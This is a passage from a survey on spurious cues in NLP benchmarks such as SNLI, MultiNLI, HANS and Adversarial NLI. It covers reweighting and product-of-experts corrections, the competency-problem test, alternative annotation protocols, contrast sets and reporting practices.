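With ε = 0.01, the weight of 1,000 falls to 91. A larger ε makes the weights more equal and corrects less.

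Liu and colleagues tried a third approach, adversarial training. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from the main model's internal vector for the hypothesis, while the main model is trained to change that vector so the prediction becomes harder. They also gave some items extra weight, depending on whether those items contained strong patterns.

The table compares results on SNLI. The two papers define Hard items differently, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

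| Method and network | Whole test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting phrases (ESIM) | 87.6% → 86.2% | 97.6% → 92.1% | 68.2% → 70.9% |
| Weights with ε = 0.01 (DIIN) | 87.0% → 78.9% | 93.5% → 80.7% | 73.8% → 75.4% |
| Weights with ε = 0.1 (DIIN) | 87.0% → 83.6% | 93.5% → 87.3% | 73.8% → 76.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra weights (InferSent) | 84.5% → 80.9% | 97.2% → 78.2% | 58.9% → 67.3% |

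All four corrections lost more on Easy items than they gained on Hard ones. The cues had helped raise the Easy scores, so these losses don't mean the corrections failed. But a model that understood the sentences should do well on Easy items too, and the losses suggest that these models often had not learned anything that could replace the cues. The milder weights did better than the stronger ones on both subsets. On MultiNLI, none of the weights that Zhang and colleagues tried improved the score on Hard items, though all of them improved a MultiNLI-trained model's score on JOCI, whose cues are different.

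### Results for the product of experts

A product of experts removes only what its cue-based model has learned. For HANS, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* uses a cue-based model that focuses on distinguishing entailment from non-entailment. An older type of network gained about three points on HANS and reached 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. BERT reached 67.9% on HANS and 83.0% on ordinary MultiNLI items. HANS scores varied widely between runs, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

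Correcting for cues in the hypotheses may also bring little improvement. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) reports that ordinary BERT-Base was only 4 points below the best expected result on the Hard items of MultiNLI. The model was more vulnerable to the word overlap in HANS.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak network as its cue-based model, so the cues need not be named. It assumes that a weak network will learn the shortcuts first. The method greatly improved results on the non-entailments in HANS and slightly worsened them on ordinary MultiNLI items. However, the assumption can fail. On reading comprehension with misleading sentences, mixing the product with ordinary training worked best. The paper suggests that the weak network had also learned something useful there, which the product then discouraged the main model from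 learning.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) repeated the method on SNLI, with very small effects. Accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of items on which the model agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. The fall in agreement is hard to interpret because the paper gives two figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 45.8% and 57.7%. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as that model is right. If the 45.8% figure is correct, the fall brought agreement close to that level, but if the 57.7% figure is correct, agreement was already too low before the correction.

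The method also differs from a true product of experts because it divides each item's weight by a power of the hypothesis-only model's confidence, whether or not that model is right. An item with a misleading cue therefore loses influence, whereas a true product would give it more. On 150 test items with negation and high word overlap, the corrected model scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six items. The paper has no results on HANS or on Hard items, so it provides little evidence on whether the product of experts still works with newer networks.

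### Should any single word predict the label?

All of these repairs need some idea of which patterns count as cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict answer for tasks that are supposed to test language understanding. In what they call a competency problem, no single feature gives any information about the label:

P(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature xᵢ and every label y.

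They reason that context can always change what a word contributes. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning, so a program that understands reviews shouldn't need to rely on the word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact, even if it also holds outside the dataset.

The definition leads to a simple statistical test. If a word occurs in n items and a share p̂ of them have a certain label, calculate

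z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, or 1/3 in SNLI. The result is the number of standard errors between the observed share and p₀. With so many different words in SNLI, some will have a z of 3 or 4 by luck. A threshold of about 5 makes such false alarms unlikely.

The test gives these values for three of the SNLI cues discussed earlier, treating the phrase "in the" as a feature:

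| Feature | Label | n | p̂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opposing" | Entailment | 5 | 100% | 3.2 |
| "sleeping" | Contradiction | 108 | 88% | 12.1 |
| "in the" | Contradiction | 33,127 | 42% | 33.5 |

The test rightly ignores "opposing" but ranks "in the" far above "sleeping", although "sleeping" predicts the label much better. For a fixed skew, z grows with the square root of n, so a large enough dataset will make almost any skew detectable. A word whose share is 34% instead of 33.3% reaches a z of 5 after 125,000 uses. Gardner and colleagues concluded that, if the people writing the data have any bias at all, a dataset will depart more detectably from a competency problem as it grows. A high z is good evidence that a skew is real, but it doesn't show that the skew is large or that a model uses it.

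### Objections to complete balance

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argued that balancing single words is not enough and that balancing every combination of words would be too much. Stronger models keep finding weaker and more complicated patterns, so after single words, researchers would have to balance pairs of words, then longer combinations. Feng and colleagues' artificial dataset of code words, for example, would pass the single-word test, yet a model can solve it by memorising pairs. But if researchers balanced every combination, a model would have nothing left to learn the task from.

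Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some of these correlations are common-sense knowledge. Bananas are usually yellow, and people assume a banana is yellow unless told otherwise. Balancing "banana" across colours would require as many blue bananas as yellow ones, and a model trained on such data would lose this sensible default. They would rather give models richer context, let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and rely less on training with large labelled datasets.

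Balance is easier to justify in a test meant to show whether a model can use the context it gets. A question about the color of a green banana in a picture serves that purpose well, because a model that always answers "yellow" should get it wrong. Balancing the training data in the same way has a drawback, because the model also needs to learn that bananas are usually yellow.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questioned whether correlation is the right thing to measure. Using a small artificial grammar, he showed that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would not change the label. A word can also be uncorrelated with the label even when changing it would change the label. If half of the reviews containing "not" are favourable, the word has a z of zero, but deleting it from "not good" or "not bad" reverses the meaning of the review. A model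 that ignored "not" because it predicts nothing by itself would make serious mistakes.

Eisenstein added that words will be uncorrelated with labels only in very rare circumstances, so a test that flags every correlation can't pick out the harmful ones. To identify those, researchers need to know something about the subject and how people produced the data. For example, they can use the z-test to find that "sleeping" is correlated with contradiction in SNLI, but they have to read the instructions to the workers to understand why.

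## Collecting and reporting benchmarks so that cues are rarer

Much of the advice from the 2017 and 2018 studies was about how to collect data. Schwartz and colleagues thought better instructions might reduce the cues in story endings, and Poliak and colleagues thought a wider range of source texts might help with inference data. Re-collecting the story endings with better instructions had modest success. Three larger trials on natural language inference followed in 2020 and 2021, and Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, took part in all of them.

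### Five ways to ask for a hypothesis

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had 19 professional annotators write hypotheses for text from Wikipedia. They compared five methods and collected 8,500 training pairs with each:

- Standard: the annotator reads a sentence and writes one hypothesis per label, as in MultiNLI.
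- Paragraph: the premise is a whole paragraph.
- Edit the premise: each text box already contains a copy of the premise, which the annotator changes to fit the label.
- Edit another sentence: each box contains a similar sentence that a program has found.
- Contrast: the annotator sees two similar premises and writes one sentence that is true only of the first and one that is false only of the first.

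The contrast method gives no neutral pairs, because the researchers found no simple way to ask for them.

One premise describes a standpoint believed to "promote" Deaf people's right to a collective space. To write a contradiction, the annotator changed "promote" to "demote" and cut the end of the sentence. Most of the words in the contradiction came from Wikipedia, so the annotator's habits had less influence on the wording.

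The researchers trained RoBERTa on each dataset with and without the premises. To test whether the data also helped with other tasks, they trained a network on one of the datasets, then trained a separate copy of it on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks, and combined the scores.

| Method | Hypothesis only | With the premise | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
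|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edit another sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrast (two labels) | 56.9% | 91.6% | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| No inference data | – | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |

Editing the premise reduced cues the most. The hypothesis-only score fell by 17.5 points, while the score with the premise included fell by only 2, so noisier labels can't explain the drop. In the standard data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses with "never" are contradictions. The strongest word cue in the edited premises is "years", and only 135 of its 239 uses are labeled neutral, its most common label. Editing didn't save time, though, since annotators took three to four minutes per prompt with every method.

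The standard data still gave the best SuperGLUE scores with both networks. With RoBERTa, between two thirds and three quarters of the standard data's lead over the paragraph and editing methods comes from two tasks, COPA and a set of pronoun problems on which few of the models beat chance. With XLNet, the lead over the paragraph method comes almost entirely from COPA, where the gap is four questions out of 100. The trial is therefore good evidence that none of the alternatives produced better training data, but weaker evidence that they produced worse data.

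### Pairing sentences by program

If the cues come from people writing hypotheses, dataset builders could stop asking people to write hypotheses. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, used programs to find pairs of sentences and asked workers only to label them. One program searched news text or Wikipedia for similar sentences. It paired "His work was heavily criticised as unscientific by his contemporaries" with a sentence about someone whose contemporaries admired his work, and a worker labelled the pair a contradiction. Another program took matching Wikipedia sentences in English and a second language, and translated the non-English sentence into English.

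Labelling is cheaper than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many pairs. Each test set had fewer than 250 pairs. The last column shows the change in RoBERTa's average score on five SuperGLUE tasks when it was trained on each dataset first.

| Data | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline | With the premise | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 47.8% | 38.1% | 79.4% | +0.3 |
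| Written, Wikipedia | 32.1% | 35.5% | 74.2% | −0.5 |
| Matched, news | 38.8% | 44.3% | 65.8% | −3.9 |
| Matched, Wikipedia | 44.6% | 45.0% | 64.9% | −5.3 |
| Translated, Wikipedia | 32.4% | 40.5% | 67.1% | −3.7 |

A hypothesis-only classifier beat the majority baseline only on the written news data. The other datasets may be too small for a classifier to learn their cues. Vania and colleagues add that the low scores may reflect poorer data rather than fewer cues, and their annotators agreed less often about the automatically paired sentences. Training on the paired data clearly lowered RoBERTa's performance on other tasks, but all five datasets improved BERT's slightly and by similar amounts.

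The automatic methods also strengthened word overlap between premise and hypothesis, a cue that a hypothesis-only model can't detect. In the written news data, the two sentences shared 23.5% of their distinct words on average when the label was entailment and about 18% otherwise. In the matched news data, the figures were 46.6% and about 22%. A program that looks for similar sentences will find some near-copies, which are usually entailments. A model trained on these pairs is even more likely to learn the overlap shortcut that HANS exposed.

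### Linguists who check the data each week

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), Parrish, Huang and colleagues kept human writers but adjusted the instructions as the data came in. Three groups of 30 to 37 crowd workers wrote hypotheses for sentences from *Slate* magazine over five one-week rounds. One group worked in the usual way. For the other two, five linguists examined each round's data and set new rules for the next round. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chat room.

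The linguists used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the words that best predicted each label, and after every round they banned another five to seven words in hypotheses with that label. They also paid small bonuses for optional challenges, such as using none of the premise's content words. For the premise "and she doesn't floss while driving", one worker met this challenge with the neutral hypothesis "The woman has an automated car".

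Such a ban could create the reverse cue, and Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deleting items could do the same. But the average association between words and labels fell from round to round in both groups with linguists, while it rose in the group without them.

Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups as the training data grew, but it rose less in the groups with linguists. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and accuracy stayed above chance in all three. The word-overlap cue also became slightly weaker. A classifier given only the amount of overlap beat the majority baseline by 9.5 points on the ordinary data and by 8.1 and 6.9 on the other two sets.

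The new items were also somewhat harder for a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI. By the end, it scored 87% on the ordinary items, 82% on items from the group with linguists and 84% on items from the group with the chat room. But the gap between the ordinary items and the linguist group's items was already 2 points after the first round, before the linguists had changed anything, so their rules account for about 3 of the final 5 points.

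Including the linguists' time, each pair cost about 38 cents with the usual method, 50 cents with linguists and 60 cents with the chat room. The chat room took another eight to ten hours of expert time a week and had no measurable effect on the data. Parrish and colleagues trained models on each of the three datasets and found no clear differences in their results on MultiNLI and a harder inference test.

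### Why fewer cues did not make better training data

Some of these comparisons were unlikely to show a benefit. MultiNLI's hypotheses contain the usual cues, so a model that has learned to associate "never" with contradiction has an advantage there that a model trained on cleaner data lacks. On the harder test, Adversarial NLI, models trained on ordinary inference data score close to chance. HANS was a more suitable test, and the data collected with linguists somewhat improved performance on it in the last two rounds, but the improvement was statistically significant only for a model that had trained on MultiNLI first.

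The SuperGLUE comparisons have a different weakness. The network trains again on each new task, so it may unlearn a cue from the first dataset that no longer works, and that cue may then do little harm.

Removing a cue also doesn't give a model anything more to learn from. The new methods changed the labels and the style of the sentences too. On a set of inference problems written by experts, models trained on the standard Wikipedia data reached a correlation of 0.41 with the right labels, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for models trained on data from the paragraph and editing methods. Bowman and colleagues suggest that a blank text box encourages a kind of creativity that is useful in training, and that cues are a tolerable side effect. They didn't measure creativity, so this is a guess. They also suggest that the new methods may still be useful for test data, where a low hypothesis-only score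 matters more.

### Recognising the writer

Individual writers' habits are a problem too, especially when a few people write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

In the first experiment, adding a code that identified each item's writer to BERT's input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The code contains no information about the subject of a question, but a model can use it to predict answers from the writer's habits.

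BERT could also often identify the writer from the text. Its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA. On MultiNLI, where more writers shared the work more evenly, the scores were below 0.5.

To see whether this affects test scores, Geva and colleagues held back all the items by certain writers, trained on the rest, and tested on the held-back items. For five groups of less productive OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but accuracy was lower for all five. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

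Some people write harder questions, so as a check, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one writer's items into the training set, replacing the same number of other items. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for the most productive writers of both multiple-choice datasets, but hardly changed on MultiNLI. If the questions were just harder, training on a few others by the same person shouldn't help so much. However, part of this effect could come from writers returning to the same topics, even if they have no distinctive style.

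Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test items. This would not remove habits that most writers share, such as writing "sleeping" in SNLI's contradictions.

### Writing against a model

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write items that a current model would get wrong. Their procedure, which they repeated for three rounds, was as follows:

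1. Give a crowd worker a short passage and a label.
2. Have the worker write a hypothesis for that label, and show the worker what the model predicts.
3. If the model is right, let the worker try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times later.
4. If the model is wrong, have two other people check the label, with a third in case they disagree.
5. Train a stronger model on the new data and start the next round.

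In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The worker wrote "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field". The sentence follows from the passage, but the model classified it as "neutral".

The test sets contain only items that fooled a model and passed the check. The training data also include items that failed to fool the model. The model to fool was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in each of the other two. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy after training on different data. Random guessing would score about 33%.

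| Input and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts, all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Hypothesis only, all data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| Hypothesis only, Adversarial NLI | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% | 51.9% |

A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI does no better than chance on the new items. The procedure makes this likely, because the opponent models had learned the cues in those two datasets. They would rarely misclassify a hypothesis containing "nobody" if the right label was contradiction. But the last row shows that the new hypotheses have their own cues, though much weaker ones than SNLI's.

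Giving RoBERTa the passage as well as the hypothesis raised its accuracy by less than 3 points in the second and third rounds. Nie and colleagues considered whether their training data caused this, but rejected that explanation because a model trained only on the new data scored 86% on MultiNLI. They concluded that the test items are very difficult. Even so, RoBERTa's 44.4% in the third round is almost no evidence that it can combine a passage with a hypothesis.

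Adversarial NLI also kept some workers out of its training data, as Geva and colleagues had advised, and reported only "negligible" differences on those workers' test items. Its scores suggest a larger effect. A RoBERTa model that had not trained on Adversarial NLI got 31.1% on the whole test set and 31.4% on the excluded workers' items. After training, the scores were 53.7% and 49.7%. BERT had no gap before training and a 5-point gap afterwards. So the excluded workers' items were no harder to begin with, and the models had probably learned something about the other workers.

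### Small edits that change the answer

Another way to neutralise a cue is to keep it in place and change the right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small changes to test items, usually so that the label changed. A contrast set is a group of such near-identical items. Here is a pair from MC-TACO, a dataset about time and frequency:

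| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Tom is a "dissolute alcoholic" | Tom "keeps very healthy habits" |
| Question | How frequently does Tom drink? | (the same) |
| Suggested answer | Every other night | (the same) |
| Label | Likely | Unlikely |

A model without the context receives identical input for both items, so it must give the same answer twice and will get exactly one right, whatever cues it has learned from the question or the suggested answer. Gardner and colleagues also calculate consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. On pairs like this one, a model without the context has 50% accuracy and 0% consistency. Flipping a coin for each item would give 25% consistency.

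This works only if the edit is in the part the model doesn't receive. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers revise 2,500 SNLI pairs, sometimes changing the premise and sometimes the hypothesis. For a premise about students in a lecture hall, a worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field". A hypothesis-only model could label both pairs correctly, since "indoors" is a typical word in SNLI's entailments and a specific new location suggests a contradiction.

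Each original pair in their finished dataset comes with two new premises and two new hypotheses, one for each of the other labels. The original hypothesis thus appears three times with three different labels, and a hypothesis-only model can get only one of them right. In principle, it could get both new hypotheses right, so the highest score it could reach is

(1 + 2) / 5 = 60%.

A hypothesis-only network trained on the original pairs labelled 69% of the original items correctly, but one trained on the original and revised pairs together did hardly better than chance.

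The revised pairs were also hard for models given both sentences. BERT trained on original pairs was more than 30 points less accurate when the test pairs had revised premises. Training on both types of pairs improved its scores on all the test sets, though some of the gain may come from having about five times as many examples. Kaushik and colleagues found similar effects with film reviews. A network trained on original reviews got 79.3% of original reviews right but only 55.7% of revised ones. After training on both, it got 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the revised ones right.

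Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25 points lower on them than on the original tests. Writing 1,000 items often took about a week of one person's work. They advise dataset designers to write these items themselves, before publication, and not to choose edits because they fool a particular model. Good results on a contrast set don't prove that a model understands the task, since nobody can write every relevant variation and the edited text may contain new cues.

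### What adversarial collection can measure

Bowman and Dahl argue that finding items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They set out four requirements: a higher score should mean that a model is better at the task, the labels should be reliable, the test should be large or hard enough to detect real differences, and it should not reward harmful social biases. Choosing items that a model gets wrong makes a test harder, but it doesn't ensure that the items cover the whole task or that their labels are correct.

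Some disagreements about labels can't be settled by checking the labels for mistakes. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say no, but some people, including regulators, have argued that it does. A model trained on many such items can learn which answer people usually give, and then score higher than any single person without understanding the sentences any better.

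Supporters of adversarial collection argue first that ordinary benchmarks quickly stop being useful. Bowman and Dahl quote two reasons from the documentation of DynaBench, a platform that collects items written to fool models: "benchmarks saturate" and "benchmarks have artifacts". Nie and colleagues had argued more fully in 2019 that if a model relies on a cue, people can exploit it to fool the model, and their items become training data that weaken the cue. When a test becomes too easy, researchers can collect another round. They can also use several types of model as opponents, so that the items don't target the weaknesses of just one. Nie and colleagues add that the challenge of fooling a model motivates people to write better items.

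The hypothesis-only scores on Adversarial NLI give this argument some support, as they fell from 51.0% in the first round to 41.5% in the third. But the results also illustrate Bowman and Dahl's objection that such a test favours models unlike the opponent:

| Model, trained on all data | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
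| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

RoBERTa leads XLNet by 6 points on the items written against BERT but trails it by 4 in the third round, where the items were written against RoBERTa. The passages also changed between rounds, but one would expect this reversal if the ranking depends on which model the items were written against. These test sets are therefore a poor way to decide which of the two models is better.

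The two sides disagree less about other uses. Bowman and Dahl accept that regular contests, in which people try to fool several systems, could be useful alongside an ordinary benchmark. Nie and colleagues were collecting training data as well as building a test, and the objection about rankings doesn't apply to training data.

An ordinary benchmark that meets all four requirements would be expensive. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes far more items than detecting one from 80% to 81%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars, even with optimistic assumptions about how fast people work. Using harder items reduces the number needed, which is a practical reason to keep looking for ways to write them.

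### Reporting rules and the incentives against them

Reporting a partial-input baseline takes little work by comparison. Poliak and colleagues recommended it for inference, and in 2018 Kaushik and Lipton recommended that papers introducing a reading-comprehension dataset or model report partial-input results too. If a new network is supposed to match questions with passages better, but its passage-only score rises as much as its full score, better matching can't explain the improvement. Kaushik and Lipton also recommended shortening the passage to find out how much of it a model needs.

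Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the publication process discourages researchers from following these rules. Reviewers may prefer a dataset paper that leaves out an unflattering baseline, or a model paper with an appealing explanation over one whose experiments undermine the explanation. They offered no data on this, but Bowman and Dahl describe a similar case. Researchers who want their test results from SuperGLUE must also run a test for gender bias, yet most of their papers leave out the result. Among other changes, Bowman and Dahl suggest releasing only a combined score, so that researchers can't omit the unflattering part.

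Many benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, now hide their test labels, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test or to include the answers in its training data. But hiding labels doesn't remove cues, and it makes it harder for outsiders to run partial-input tests. Bowman and colleagues had to compare their five methods on SuperGLUE's validation data because the test server doesn't allow extensive experiments. Organisers can avoid this problem by running partial-input baselines themselves before they publish the benchmark. Replacing the test items helps against memorised answers, but the old cues are likely to return if the same people follow the same instructions.

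Current practice is uneven. RECON and XL-DocBench exclude questions that models could answer without the documents. SEA-NLI reports a hypothesis-only check, but it used models that had not trained on the benchmark's hypotheses. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets for their 2026 toolkit BenchMarker and found that 23% reported no quality control. The proportion without a choices-only baseline is presumably higher, since quality control can take many other forms. The toolkit also checks items against 19 rules educators use to write exam questions, such as making every wrong option plausible. According to its audit, every HellaSwag item examined breaks at least two of these rules.

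A simple check for answer cues can go undone for a long time, even on a widely used dataset. Researchers have routinely reported accuracy above 98% on one such collection of real and fake news articles. In 2026, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* reported a perfect score for a classifier that received only each article's subject label. The real articles have two labels and the fake ones have six others, so the label alone gives the answer. The name of the news agency Reuters also appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. About a fifth of the test articles are also in the training set unless researchers remove duplicates.

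Correcting all three problems lowered a simple classifier's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98. The classifier still reached 0.93 without the 1,000 words it relied on most, so most of the difference between the two groups was spread across the publishers' writing styles. None of the three models trained on the news articles beat the majority baseline on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political claims.
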